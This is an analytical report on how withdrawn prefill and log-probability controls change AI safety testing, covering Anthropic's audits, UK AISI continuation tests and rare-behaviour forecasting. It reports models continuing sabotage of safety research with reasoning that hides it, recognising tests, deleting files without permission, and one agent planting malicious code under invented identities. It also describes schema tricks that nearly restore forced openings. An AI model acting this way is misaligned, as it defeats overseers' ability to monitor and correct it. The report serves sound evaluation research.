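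Anthropic's API reference, *Messages*, describes a narrow case in which a request may still end with assistant text. If one model refuses partway through a reply, the customer can append the partial reply and retry on an eligible fallback model, so that they keep a discount on the repeated input. The appended text must be the first model's partial reply, so customers can't use this exception to prefill text of their own choosing.

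### What developers lost and what replaced it

For data in a fixed format, the main replacement for prefill is structured outputs. The customer supplies a schema requiring, for example, a name, a size and a price, and the API constrains the model's reply to fit it. Anthropic made this feature generally available on 29 January 2026, a week before it released Opus 4.6. For classification, a customer can also define a tool that accepts only certain labels. Both are good replacements, and arguably better than prefilling an opening brace, which made the reply start like JSON but didn't guarantee that the whole reply would be valid.

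For other uses, customers can now only request what prefill guaranteed. To avoid an introduction such as "Here is the summary", Anthropic suggests telling the model to answer directly and deleting any introduction that still appears. Reminders that used to go in a prefill, such as a character's name in a long role-play, can go in the user's message. Anthropic says customers who used prefill to overcome mistaken refusals should now need only a clear prompt, because Claude has become better at deciding when to refuse. If Claude still refuses a legitimate request, the customer can no longer write the start of its answer.

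The change is clearest in the replacement for continuing an interrupted reply, where the customer quotes the end of the reply in a new user message and asks the model to carry on from there. Even if the words are identical, the model now receives them as the user's claim about what it wrote. It also starts a new reply, as it does after a full-turn prefill, and can refuse to continue.

Structured outputs may not be an entirely harmless substitute for prefill. A schema restricts which tokens the model can choose, much as an extreme logit bias does. In principle, a customer could write a schema whose first field permits only one sentence, such as an agreement to help, and whose second field is free text. This would nearly restore partial-turn prefill, though a model that always thinks before answering could still reason about the request before writing the forced sentence.

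### What the check on reasoning does to full-turn prefill

Anthropic still lets customers write complete earlier replies for the model, but in the second half of 2026 it introduced a check that complicates editing real conversations.

When a Claude model thinks, the API returns its reasoning in an encrypted thinking block. The customer's program sends the block back with the next request so that the model can build on its earlier reasoning. On the newest models, the API checks that everything before the block has not changed since the model produced it, including the system prompt, the list of tools and all earlier messages. Anthropic calls this preserved thinking.

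Anthropic says in *Preserved thinking*, a notice to customers, that this restriction is meant to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output without permission. Although the reasoning blocks are encrypted, a user could edit the conversation before one and get Claude to decrypt and print its contents. Anthropic says that distillers do this on an industrial scale, sometimes with thousands of fake accounts, and that the resulting models can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards.

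Anthropic first applied the check to new accounts, where it saw the most abuse of this kind. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the check applies by default only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Older accounts get an error only if they opt in, according to *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. On Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, the check applies to every account.

The effect on full-turn prefill depends on how the tester builds the conversation. If the tester invents all of it, there are no thinking blocks to check. Anthropic requires customers to return thinking blocks only when the model is partway through using tools, and with adaptive thinking, where the model decides when to think, assistant turns don't have to begin with one. Testers can therefore still use an invented conversation of ordinary messages on Fable 5.2.

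A tester can also let the model have a real conversation and add an invented reply at the end. Anthropic's developer guide to preserved thinking allows something very similar, where another company's model takes a turn. The customer appends that turn as text or a tool call, and Claude's earlier reasoning remains valid. The API has no evident way to tell such a turn from one that a tester wrote by hand.

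The check detects changes to earlier parts of a conversation. Suppose a tester has a ten-turn conversation with Fable 5.2 and then rewrites the user's third message. Reasoning from the first two turns stays valid because nothing before it has changed. Reasoning from the third turn onwards fails the check, and the API rejects the request. The tester can remove the invalid reasoning blocks or set an option that makes the API drop them. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, the request then succeeds without that reasoning.

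The visible text of an edited conversation can therefore still reach the model, but without the reasoning that originally accompanied it. This could change the result of a propensity test. If a tester edits a transcript so that the model appears to have agreed to hide a mistake, the model will receive the agreement but not the reasoning that followed it, and might behave differently than if it had received both. On Opus 5.5, an older account may be able to send the edited conversation with the original reasoning, while a newer one gets an error or has to leave the reasoning out.

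Testers also can't make up the reasoning, because each block carries an encrypted signature that the API uses to verify that Claude produced it. A full-turn prefill on these models can put a decision in the model's earlier replies, but it can't add convincing private reasoning behind that decision. This may make the invented turn easier to spot. At high effort, Fable 5.2 thinks before almost every reply, so a turn without thinking would be unusual. Wang and colleagues tested an earlier model in their experiment on planted opinions and didn't examine this.

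OpenAI has a related but apparently milder arrangement. In its guide to GPT-6.2, it tells developers to look for edits to earlier instructions or tool calls, and to keep the start of the conversation unchanged if they want to preserve the model's reasoning. The warning concerns quality and cost rather than distillation, because a model that loses access to its earlier reasoning may give worse answers or spend tokens repeating work.

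### OpenAI's reasoning models and the loss of log-probabilities

OpenAI has never relied on prefill as Anthropic did. Its API accepts assistant messages but has no documented way to make the model continue an unfinished one. Its Predicted Outputs feature lets customers supply text that the reply is likely to contain, which resembles prefill but only speeds up the response where the model would have written the same text anyway.

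OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for one of its main APIs, still includes the two controls that OpenAI offers, logit bias and log-probabilities. Customers can request up to twenty likely tokens at each position, compared with five in OpenAI's 2023 guide. The reference says that support for settings varies between models, particularly reasoning models, but it doesn't list which models accept logit bias.

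Users noticed that OpenAI's reasoning models lacked log-probabilities. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one developer said they had to remove the setting after moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, and asked how else to measure the model's confidence. Another user replied that reasoning models had lacked the feature since the first one, o1-preview. In August 2025 Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, listed log-probabilities, logit bias and temperature among the settings that reasoning models didn't support.

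OpenAI has since brought log-probabilities back in some cases. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them if the customer sets reasoning effort to "none", and give an error at any other level. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, "none" is the default for GPT-5.2. A tester can therefore read that model's log-probabilities at its default setting, but the results describe the model without reasoning and may not apply when reasoning is on.

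This route isn't available on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists "low" as the lowest effort level, and EvoLink, a reseller, reports that the model rejects requests for log-probabilities. OpenAI offers "none" on GPT-5.6, and EvoLink lists it for GPT-6.1 Terra but not for GPT-6.1 Sol. Testers can't safely assume that models with similar names have the same controls, or that a "none" setting always restores log-probabilities.

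OpenAI's API has sometimes failed to return log-probabilities properly even where it permits them. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the chosen token but gave a server error when asked for two or more candidates. One user later got twenty candidates from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. This looks like a fault rather than a policy, because OpenAI has a separate error message for settings it doesn't allow. Either way, safety testers can't see the probability of a rare alternative token while the error lasts.

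OpenAI's restrictions on logit bias are less clear. In a third thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user found that a non-reasoning version of GPT-5 accepted logit bias but not log-probabilities. OpenAI then scheduled that version for shutdown in July 2026, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo for shutdown in October. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 still have no listed shutdown dates, but customers who want OpenAI's strongest models have to use reasoning models.

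### Possible reasons for restricting log-probabilities

OpenAI has not published a reason for withholding log-probabilities from reasoning models, but it may want to protect them from copying. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues and Finlayson and colleagues separately showed that customers could use an API's token probabilities, sometimes combined with logit bias, to work out hidden details of a commercial model, such as its internal dimensions. OpenAI and Google responded by changing their APIs to make this harder.

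Log-probabilities are also useful for distillation, since they carry more information than the text alone. The user who answered the question about GPT-5 mini suspected that OpenAI wanted to hide this kind of information, but offered no inside knowledge.

Some evidence suggests that concern about copying doesn't fully explain the restrictions. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, its own API rejected requests for log-probabilities. Anyone could download the model and read them, so the refusal protected nothing. DeepSeek may not have built the feature for a model that writes its reasoning before its answer.

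The feature is also less informative on such a model. If r stands for the reasoning and y for the answer, the chance of an answer to request x is

P(y | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(y | x, r)

An ordinary log-probability on the final answer gives the probability of that answer only for the reasoning the model happened to write. For example, a model might have to either report a colleague's mistake or hide it. In 90% of runs its reasoning favours reporting, and it then has a 0.1% chance of hiding the mistake. In the other 10% its reasoning favours hiding, and the chance is 99.9%. The model hides the mistake about 10% of the time overall, but any single readout would give either 0.1% or 99.9%.

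Log-probabilities save less work in estimating the rate of a rare behaviour on a reasoning model, because a tester would still have to sample the reasoning many times. Losing access to them is more serious for people who use models without reasoning. Their main alternative is to run the model repeatedly and count how often the behaviour occurs, and they would need about 3,000 runs without a single occurrence to be 95% confident that its rate was below 0.1%.

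### Other developers, resellers and open-weight models

Google, by contrast, was promoting log-probabilities in 2025 for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, though it didn't offer a logit bias setting for those models. Partial-turn prefill was also easy to find outside Anthropic that year. DeepSeek, Mistral, Moonshot and Alibaba all documented it under names such as "prefix completion" and "partial mode". To use it, the customer marks the last assistant message as unfinished.

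Buying a model through a reseller doesn't usually restore a control that the developer has removed. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) treats prefill as unavailable whether customers reach these Claude models directly, through Amazon's or Google's cloud, or through LiteLLM, a program that connects to many providers. Anthropic also applies its check on reasoning to customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. When OpenRouter launched Fable 5.1, however, it told customers that an edited conversation might fail or succeed depending on which provider served the request.

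Software between a tester and the model can change a request without the tester noticing. When Claude stopped accepting prefill, requests from some users of Agno, a framework for building AI agents, failed. Agno fixed this by automatically adding a user message whenever a conversation ended with an assistant message. This is sensible for most customers, but it turns a partial-turn prefill into a full-turn one. An evaluator using the framework could believe that the model had resisted an unfinished reply when it never received one. Other tools quietly remove log-probability and temperature settings when reasoning is on, so that requests succeed. Testers can be sure which controls a test used only by inspecting the request that reached the provider.

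None of these restrictions apply to someone who runs an open-weight model themselves. A provider blocks prefill by having its server reject certain requests. The model only receives a sequence of tokens, with special tokens marking where each speaker's turn begins and ends, so someone who runs it can leave the assistant's turn open after any words they like. They can also read all of the model's scores and change them before sampling. A licence might forbid some of this but can't prevent it. OpenAI's customers have no documented way to write the first words of GPT-6 Astra's reply, but Struppek and colleagues could do so with the GPT-OSS models because OpenAI had released their weights.

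## How did Anthropic's safety tests change when it withdrew prefill?

When Anthropic withdrew prefill, its published prefill score switched from measuring how Claude responded to partial-turn prefill (in November 2025) to measuring how it responded to full-turn prefill (from February 2026). Customers can still use full-turn prefill, so the new score reflects what they can do, but readers can't compare it with the old one. Matching the score to customer access is also somewhat inconsistent with Anthropic's practice of running most of its alignment tests without the safeguards that customers encounter.

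### How the audit works

Both versions of the score come from an automated behavioural audit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes the audit as the largest single source of evidence about the model's behaviour. An investigator model receives a short description of a scenario and plays every part except that of the target model, which is the one being tested. If the scenario concerned a drug company that hides dangerous side effects, the investigator would write the system prompt that gives the target a job there, the messages from its manager and the contents of any file it opens. The investigator can also write replies in the target's voice. If one approach fails, it can rewind the conversation and try another, so a single investigation may contain dozens of conversations.

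A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it on several dozen dimensions, such as fraud, flattery and attempts at self-preservation. On the dimensions for unwanted behaviour, 1 is the best score and 10 the worst. Anthropic averages the scores and compares the new model with earlier ones.

Most of the investigators since February 2026 have been "helpful-only" models, versions of Claude without the usual training to avoid harm. Anthropic expected a helpful-only Opus 4.8 to be especially good at drawing out misuse with harmful prefills, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The same audit also used prefill to make scenarios realistic. 86 of them began with a real session from inside Anthropic that gave the model a good opportunity to undermine the company or its safety work.

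The judge rates almost every transcript on every dimension, so a conversation about personal finances also gets a score for political propaganda. Anthropic therefore warns that the absolute values depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. However, the judge gives a prefill score only if the investigator used prefill, so the investigator's behavior determines which conversations count. An investigator that prefills only after a direct request has failed could produce quite a different average from one that starts with prefill.

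The score also combines how often a model misbehaves with how badly, so it is not a misbehaviour rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the example of two models that might get similar middling scores for cooperating with misuse. One gives detailed guidance on chemical weapons 25% of the time, and the other always helps to sabotage a friend's birthday party. Anthropic published more detailed charts that separate severity from frequency, but nobody could check the average itself against a red line of 1%.

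### The prefill score from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5

In the Opus 4.5 audit, "prefill susceptibility" meant concerning behaviour after a partial-turn prefill. Anthropic found that such prefills could still elicit some non-catastrophic misuse from Opus 4.5, though less than from earlier Claude models. Attempts to get high-stakes information, such as about weapons of mass destruction, consistently failed. Attempts at lesser harms, such as fake grassroots posts for social media, rarely worked. When they did, the model typically wrote only a few words before refusing, and shallow safety training alone wouldn't produce such late refusals.

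When Opus 4.6 launched three months later, Anthropic replaced the metric with "full-turn prefill susceptibility". Anthropic said it measured only full-turn prefill because end users could no longer use the other kind. Opus 4.6 did slightly better than Opus 4.5 on the new metric.

Anthropic still let the investigator use partial-turn prefill on Opus 4.6, and thought it had "some modest additional value" for getting the model to describe itself. But the company told the investigator to use unfinished replies less often and complete replies more often with every model. It also added a note to the judge's instructions for Opus 4.6 that behaviour in response to an unfinished reply didn't present an opportunity for real-world misuse and shouldn't count towards many of the scores.

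Mythos 5 and Fable 5 followed in June 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic tested it mainly as Mythos 5. Its full-turn score was worse than those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview and about level with Sonnet 4.6's. Mythos 5 was also more likely to continue misaligned actions that the prefill presented as the model's own idea. The UK AI Security Institute confirmed this in a separate test. Anthropic judged the behavior neither fully novel nor actively dangerous. In the later system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

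Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published three weeks after the one for Mythos 5, reports another small regression. Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 overall but was more susceptible to full-turn prefill and harmful system prompts. Anthropic described the absolute rates as low.

The trend didn't continue with Opus 5 in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports no significant regressions on the group of metrics that includes full-turn prefill, and says Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model in the comparison. It gives the prefill score only in a chart.

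| Model | Investigator | Investigations per model | Prefill scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Sonnet 4.5 | About 1,800 | Unfinished reply | Better than earlier Claude models |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Helpful-only Opus 4.5 | About 2,400 | Complete turns | Slightly better than Opus 4.5 |
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Helpful-only Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5 | About 2,900 | Complete turns | Worse than Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview |
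| Sonnet 5 (June 2026) | Helpful-only Mythos-class model | About 2,900 | Complete turns | Slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6 |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Helpful-only Opus 4.8, and a Mythos model | About 3,200 | Complete turns | No significant regression |

### Comparing one model with another

Readers can still compare models within a single system card under the new definition, because Anthropic reruns its audit on the older models each time. For example, Opus 4.6 did slightly better than Opus 4.5 when both were tested with full-turn prefill. But readers can't compare the November result with any later one. If a full-turn score is lower than the old partial-turn score, the model may have improved, or the test may have become easier, since full-turn prefill is the weaker technique.

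The old and new scores may also differ in whether the model could think before answering. Customers can use a partial-turn prefill on Opus 4.5 only with thinking off, while a full-turn prefill lets the model think first. If the investigator was under the same limit, the old score combined the effect of the unfinished reply with the effect of not thinking. The second effect could be substantial, since Anthropic found that turning thinking off made Opus 4.6 more likely to comply with harmful requests.

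The note to the judge creates a less obvious problem, because it may have affected scores that have nothing to do with prefill by name. Suppose two models behave identically. In a tenth of the investigations an unfinished reply leads to behaviour that deserves a 4, and the other nine tenths deserve an average of 1.2. A judge that counts everything gives the older model

0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.48

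For the newer model, the judge is told in the note to disregard what followed the unfinished replies. If those transcripts then score 1.2 like the rest, the newer model's average is 1.2, and the model appears safer although its behaviour has not changed.

The real effect was probably smaller, since Anthropic had also told the investigator to use fewer unfinished replies. The two models may not even have been treated differently. Anthropic mentions the note only for Opus 4.6, but says elsewhere in the same document that it evaluates all models with the same instructions. If the treatment did differ, the scores would correctly show which model offers more opportunity for misuse, because Opus 4.5 customers can send unfinished replies and Opus 4.6 customers can't. But the scores would be a poor guide to which model is more inclined to misbehave under the same conditions.

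Changes of investigator also limit what readers can infer. The scores don't establish that Sonnet 5 is more susceptible than Mythos 5, because a different investigator tested each model. Mythos 5 scored about the same as Sonnet 4.6 under the earlier investigator, and Sonnet 5 scored slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6 under the new one. Anthropic says that the new investigator made the audit deeper and more realistic, and that the results are not comparable with its earlier ones for Mythos 5. It couldn't rerun Mythos 5 for the Sonnet 5 report because the model was unavailable at the time.

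A model's behaviour can also depend on which model wrote the prefill. In a separate test of destructive behaviour, Anthropic took real coding sessions in which a Claude model had acted destructively without permission, such as by deleting files or altering a live database. It cut each session off just before the destructive step and let different models take up to eight further actions. Earlier experiments had shown that a model is more likely to be destructive when it continues its own session. Anthropic attributes this to selection, since each session was chosen because the model that produced it had acted destructively. It therefore used sessions from several Claude models and averaged the results.

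The main audit of Mythos 5 could have had a related problem, because Mythos 5 was one of the investigators and wrote some of the turns it then had to answer. Anthropic also ran every scenario with a helpful-only Opus 4.8 as the investigator. Results from the two investigators generally agreed, and no significant difference between models reversed depending on which one was used. Mythos 5's worse prefill score is therefore unlikely to be due to its having written its own prefills.

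A model may also score well because it noticed the test. In one scenario that used prefill to tell a story about a rogue AI, Sonnet 5 wrote in its thinking that "this is obviously a scenario designed to test whether I" would go along with it. Anthropic found more than trivial signs of such awareness in about 6% of the Sonnet 5 transcripts, mostly in the most extreme scenarios. A harmful history that the model would never have produced probably helps it recognize a test.

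Anthropic doesn't measure responses to prefill when it compares its models with other developers' models. These comparisons use Petri, a public version of the audit with fewer scenarios. In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains Petri, ran it on models from several companies. Anthropic reports the results for six measures: misaligned behaviour, stated awareness of being tested, cooperation with misuse, deception of users, flattery and encouragement of delusions. The comparison could include at least full-turn prefill, which OpenAI's API also accepts. Without a prefill measure, readers can't tell whether Mythos 5's June prefill result was poor compared with other companies' models or only compared with other Claude models.

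### Why drop a control but leave out the safeguards?

Anthropic's alignment assessments use a variety of system prompts and tools, but they mostly test the model without classifiers, the separate programs that check customers' conversations for dangerous content. The Mythos 5 assessment explicitly did not focus on the effects of such outside safeguards. A customer who asks Fable 5, the public version, for help with a biological weapon may never get an answer from the model that Anthropic tested.

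This seems inconsistent with the treatment of prefill. Anthropic discounts what a model does with an unfinished reply because customers can't send one. By the same reasoning, it might discount a harmful answer that a classifier would have stopped before it reached customers, but in that case the test conditions don't match the product.

The two choices are consistent if the rule is to test every kind of conversation that customers can send, without relying on a filter to catch the bad ones. Under that rule, the tests would keep invented earlier replies, drop unfinished replies (prefill), and run with classifiers turned off.

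It makes sense to treat the two restrictions differently, because the API rejects any unfinished reply, whatever it contains, whereas a classifier has to judge the content and will sometimes misjudge it. Safeguards also change faster than models. In the June browser tests of hidden malicious instructions, attacks on the same model, Mythos 5, succeeded in 29.7% of attempts without safeguards, 6.5% with the safeguards then in use and none with an updated set. A result for the model without safeguards stays valid when Anthropic changes its classifiers. It also applies to both versions of the model, including the one that trusted partners receive with some safeguards lifted.

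Tests with safeguards on can also be hard to interpret. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the older model Opus 4.8 can answer instead. Anthropic ran about 440 extra investigations of Fable 5 with this fallback on, all of them attempts at misuse. Fable 5 did better than other recent public models, but Opus 4.8 took over at some point in more than half of the conversations, so the score partly reflects Opus 4.8's behavior.

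With Opus 5, the same arrangement made some scores slightly worse. Anthropic says this is because dangerous requests are handed to Opus 4.8, which is less well aligned than Opus 5 and more willing to help with them. On forbidden hacking tasks, for example, the complete system scored worse than Opus 5 alone, though still better than earlier releases. Anthropic still considers the complete system safer, because Opus 4.8 is less capable of doing serious damage. That may well be right, but an evaluator who tested only the complete system could have blamed Opus 5 for Opus 4.8's worse behavior.

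So Anthropic has a reasonable case for both choices in its headline scores, but a weaker one for publishing no separate partial-turn score. It kept the technique available to its investigator on Opus 4.6 and could have reported the results separately from the measures of misuse. This omission matters most for Mythos 5. Its full-turn score shows that it was more easily led by invented replies than Opus 4.8, but not whether it would also have been worse at stopping partway through a harmful reply, which Opus 4.5 usually managed to do.

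## Why do evaluators still prefill models whose customers cannot?

Evaluators may use prefill because customers can use it too, or because it reveals something about the model that ordinary testing wouldn't. The first reason largely disappears once the provider withdraws prefill from customers, but the second still applies.

Prefill is useful to evaluators because the most worrying kinds of misbehaviour are rare. If a model sabotages its work once in 100,000 sessions, a tester who runs 1,000 sessions has only about a 1% chance of seeing it. With prefill, the tester can write the start of the sabotage and see what the model does next. Log-probabilities also help because they show how likely a reply is without the tester having to wait for the model to produce it.

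### The continuation test of Mythos 5

In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a continuation test on Claude Mythos 5, which checks whether a model placed partway through a record of its own apparent misbehaviour continues it. The setting resembled the one in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), where models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company and testers checked whether they sabotaged safety research.

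The institute ran its scenarios in two ways. The unprompted runs included no planted misbehaviour. In the continuation runs, the model's history showed it already compromising the research. In a hypothetical example, the history shows the model deleting failed cases from a safety test's results. The model would continue the sabotage if it then wrote a report that presented the remaining cases as complete.

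According to Anthropic's Mythos 5 system card, the model never compromised the research in the unprompted runs. It actively carried on in 14% of the continuation runs, versus 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The institute reran the test in July for Anthropic's Opus 5 system card. The last column of the table shows how often each model could tell real usage data from a synthetic copy when asked.

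| Model | Carried on, June | Carried on, July | Told real data from a copy, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 1% | 0.8% | 72% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 0.8% | 86% |
| Mythos Preview | 2% | 1.7% | 84% |
| Mythos 5 | 14% | 13.6% | 88% |
| Opus 5 | – | 0.1% | 95% |

The two sets of results nearly match, so Mythos 5's higher rate was probably not a fluke of one batch. Opus 5 carried on in 2 of 1,482 runs. If the runs were independent, its true rate would be between about 0.02% and 0.5%, but some runs probably shared a history, which would make the uncertainty larger.

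The 14% comes from the continuation runs and is not an ordinary rate of sabotage, since Mythos 5 compromised nothing in the unprompted runs. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes the model as about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, but that ratio is right only for the continuation runs.

A customer could imitate part of this test, because Anthropic still accepts invented earlier turns. But the institute had access to the model before its release and could read all of its reasoning. Some of the institute's invented histories also contained reasoning, and customers can't put invented reasoning in Claude's thinking blocks.

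Reading the models' reasoning was useful because the institute could compare it with their output. In 69% of the June runs in which Mythos 5 carried on from a history that included reasoning, the two didn't match, which the institute took as a sign of covert behaviour. The figure was 68% for Mythos Preview, 15% for Opus 4.7 and zero for Opus 4.8, although the two Opus models carried on so seldom that their figures must rest on few cases. In July the institute reported 15.6% for Mythos 5, but it had apparently changed how it counted, so the drop isn't evidence that the model became less covert.

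The institute gave three reasons why the continuation result might matter:

- A model might start misbehaving in real use, for example because a user's intentions were unclear at first or because a small misstep led to larger ones. If it tends to continue, the misbehaviour will last longer.
- A single misaligned copy of a model might spread its behaviour by prefilling other copies, much as a jailbreaker does.
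- A model that continues sabotage might be more likely to start something similar elsewhere, although the institute didn't know whether this was true.

It also warned that the model might never encounter such a history in deployment, and that the result's implications for real-world risk were uncertain.

The first of these reasons can be written as a product:

P(sustained sabotage) = P(start) · P(continue | start)

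Suppose two models each start to sabotage their work in one session out of 100,000. If one continues 14% of the time and the other 1%, they will produce 1.4 and 0.1 cases of sustained sabotage per million sessions, respectively. The continuation test estimates only the chance of continuing, and perhaps not very well, because the histories were invented. Circumstances that lead a model to start on its own may also encourage it to continue. Anthropic saw a similar effect when models resumed their own destructive coding sessions, so the true chance of continuing could be well above 14%.

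### Does a model that continues also start?

Anthropic's replays of those coding sessions are relevant to the institute's third reason because each model had to take the destructive step itself. In the replays, Mythos 5 was destructive about as often as Mythos Preview and more often than Opus 4.8. In the continuation test, Mythos 5 also continued sabotage more often than Opus 4.8, but Mythos Preview did so only about a seventh as often as Mythos 5, so a single underlying tendency can't explain both results.

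A later incident provides some evidence from outside safety research. In a hacking exercise, the institute had Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), one agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

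Across all the models in the institute's cyber tests, 10 of 122 runs included unauthorised actions. Mythos 5 apparently accounted for nine of them, so it stood out as it had in the continuation test. This is only one match between two tests in very different settings, and a hacking exercise rewards a model for getting past barriers. Still, Mythos 5 had looked unusual in the continuation test but not in the unprompted research scenarios.

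Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for either kind of test. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked a dozen model versions to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. When the models had only a description of the situation, the correlation between their predictions and their measured behaviour was 0.04. Seeing the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but the models did just as well when asked how capable AI agents in general would behave. They also tended to understate their own harmful behaviour.

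### Using log-probabilities to make tests realistic

Anthropic also gave the institute the probabilities that the model assigned to certain tokens in its output. Claude customers cannot get these probabilities. The institute used them to make its scenarios more realistic, so that models would be less likely to suspect a test.

The institute described the method in June only as forthcoming research, but probabilities could help. For example, a tester might ask the model whether a scenario is real and read the probability of "yes". If replacing an implausible file name raises that probability from 2% to 10%, the edit has made the scenario more convincing to the model. The tester would barely notice this change by reading the model's written answers, because almost all of them would be "no" both before and after the edit.

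Mythos 5 never mentioned the possibility of a test in the unprompted runs, and mentioned it in only 1.3% of the continuation runs. Opus 5 mentioned it in 9.8% of the unprompted runs and 2.8% of the continuation runs. But when the institute asked models to tell real usage data from a synthetic copy, they did much better than the 50% they would get by guessing. In June, the institute said its new methods had barely reduced this ability.

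A model may therefore recognise a test without mentioning it. Opus 5 continued sabotage least often and was also the best at telling real data from a copy. Its rate of 0.1% could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests or both.

### Estimating behaviour too rare to sample

Testers can also use log-probabilities to detect behaviour they would almost never see by sampling, because the log-probabilities of a reply's tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole reply. Suppose the five tokens of "I deleted the audit logs" have log-probabilities of −1.5, −6.8, −0.5, −3.0 and −2.0. Their sum is −13.8, which corresponds to a probability of about one in a million. A tester would need about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing this reply, but can calculate its probability by passing the sentence through the model once.

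Prefill and log-probabilities work well together because the model almost never writes the sentence itself, so the tester has to supply it. On a public API with both controls, the tester could prefill "I" and look for "deleted" among the likely next tokens that the API returns, but "deleted" might be too unlikely to appear there. An evaluator with direct access to the model's scores can read the score for "deleted" however unlikely it is.

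A more serious limit is that the calculation covers only one wording. The model could also write "I removed the audit logs" or confess in some entirely different way. The probability of the behaviour in response to a request x is the sum over every reply y that would count:

P(behaviour | x) = Σ P(y | x), over all replies y that show the behaviour

If 10,000 different replies showed the behaviour, each with a probability of one in a million, the model would show it 1% of the time. The probability of a single reply is therefore a lower bound on the rate of the behaviour, and may be far below the true rate. Evaluators can use it to show that a model exceeds a red line, but not that it stays below one.

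*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) addresses the related problem that customers send far more requests than testers can. The researchers wanted to predict how a model would respond to the most dangerous of, say, 100,000 requests after testing only 1,000. They chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and, for each one, used another model to write 100,000 requests for instructions. For each request, they measured the probability that a Claude model would reply with a particular harmful sentence.

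Some experiments measured only the probability of the most informative word in the sentence, given the words before it. This probability is larger than that of the whole sentence, but it describes the risk from an attacker who can prefill those earlier words.

Let p be the highest probability of the harmful output for any request in a sample of n. The researchers found that −ln p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. In the invented example below, that factor is 0.6.

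| Requests | −ln p for the worst request | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 11.5 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 8% |

To find the factor, Jones and colleagues converted each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

They then extended the line to larger values of n. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000 requests, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Across all sample sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

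They also applied the method to behaviour that didn't involve an attacker, which is closer to a propensity test. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler model. But a multiple-choice answer may not predict what a model does in a long task.

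To cover other wordings, Jones and colleagues had to go back to sampling. They collected at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests and counted any reply that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts still worked fairly well, correctly predicting in 75% of cases whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. But this took at least a million replies, and the main attraction of log-probabilities is that they avoid the need to sample so many.

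The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in requests, while a popular model handles billions of requests. They also assumed that customers would send the same kinds of requests as the testers, but attackers adapt theirs. If a model reasons before it answers, a tester would also have to sample the reasoning.

### Do models notice planted text?

A prefilled test is less informative if the model detects that it didn't write the earlier messages attributed to it. Wang and colleagues ran a continuation test with misaligned histories, then asked each model whether it had written those messages. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered no in 88% of cases, and GPT-5.2 often did too.

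Opus 4.5 may have disowned some of the text because it was reluctant to admit misbehaviour, rather than because it recognised the text as planted. The researchers had no genuine examples of it committing serious sabotage, so they couldn't check whether it would disown those too. In their experiment on trivial preferences, which avoided this problem, Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the planted opinions it disagreed with, depending on how the researchers inserted them, and never disowned text it had written. With prompts designed to help it detect planted text, it detected up to 95% of planted reasoning.

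However, models rarely mention the planted text on their own. The researchers replaced some of the assistant's messages in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 remarked on the change. A tester who searches transcripts for such remarks will therefore miss most cases where a model recognizes the planted text.

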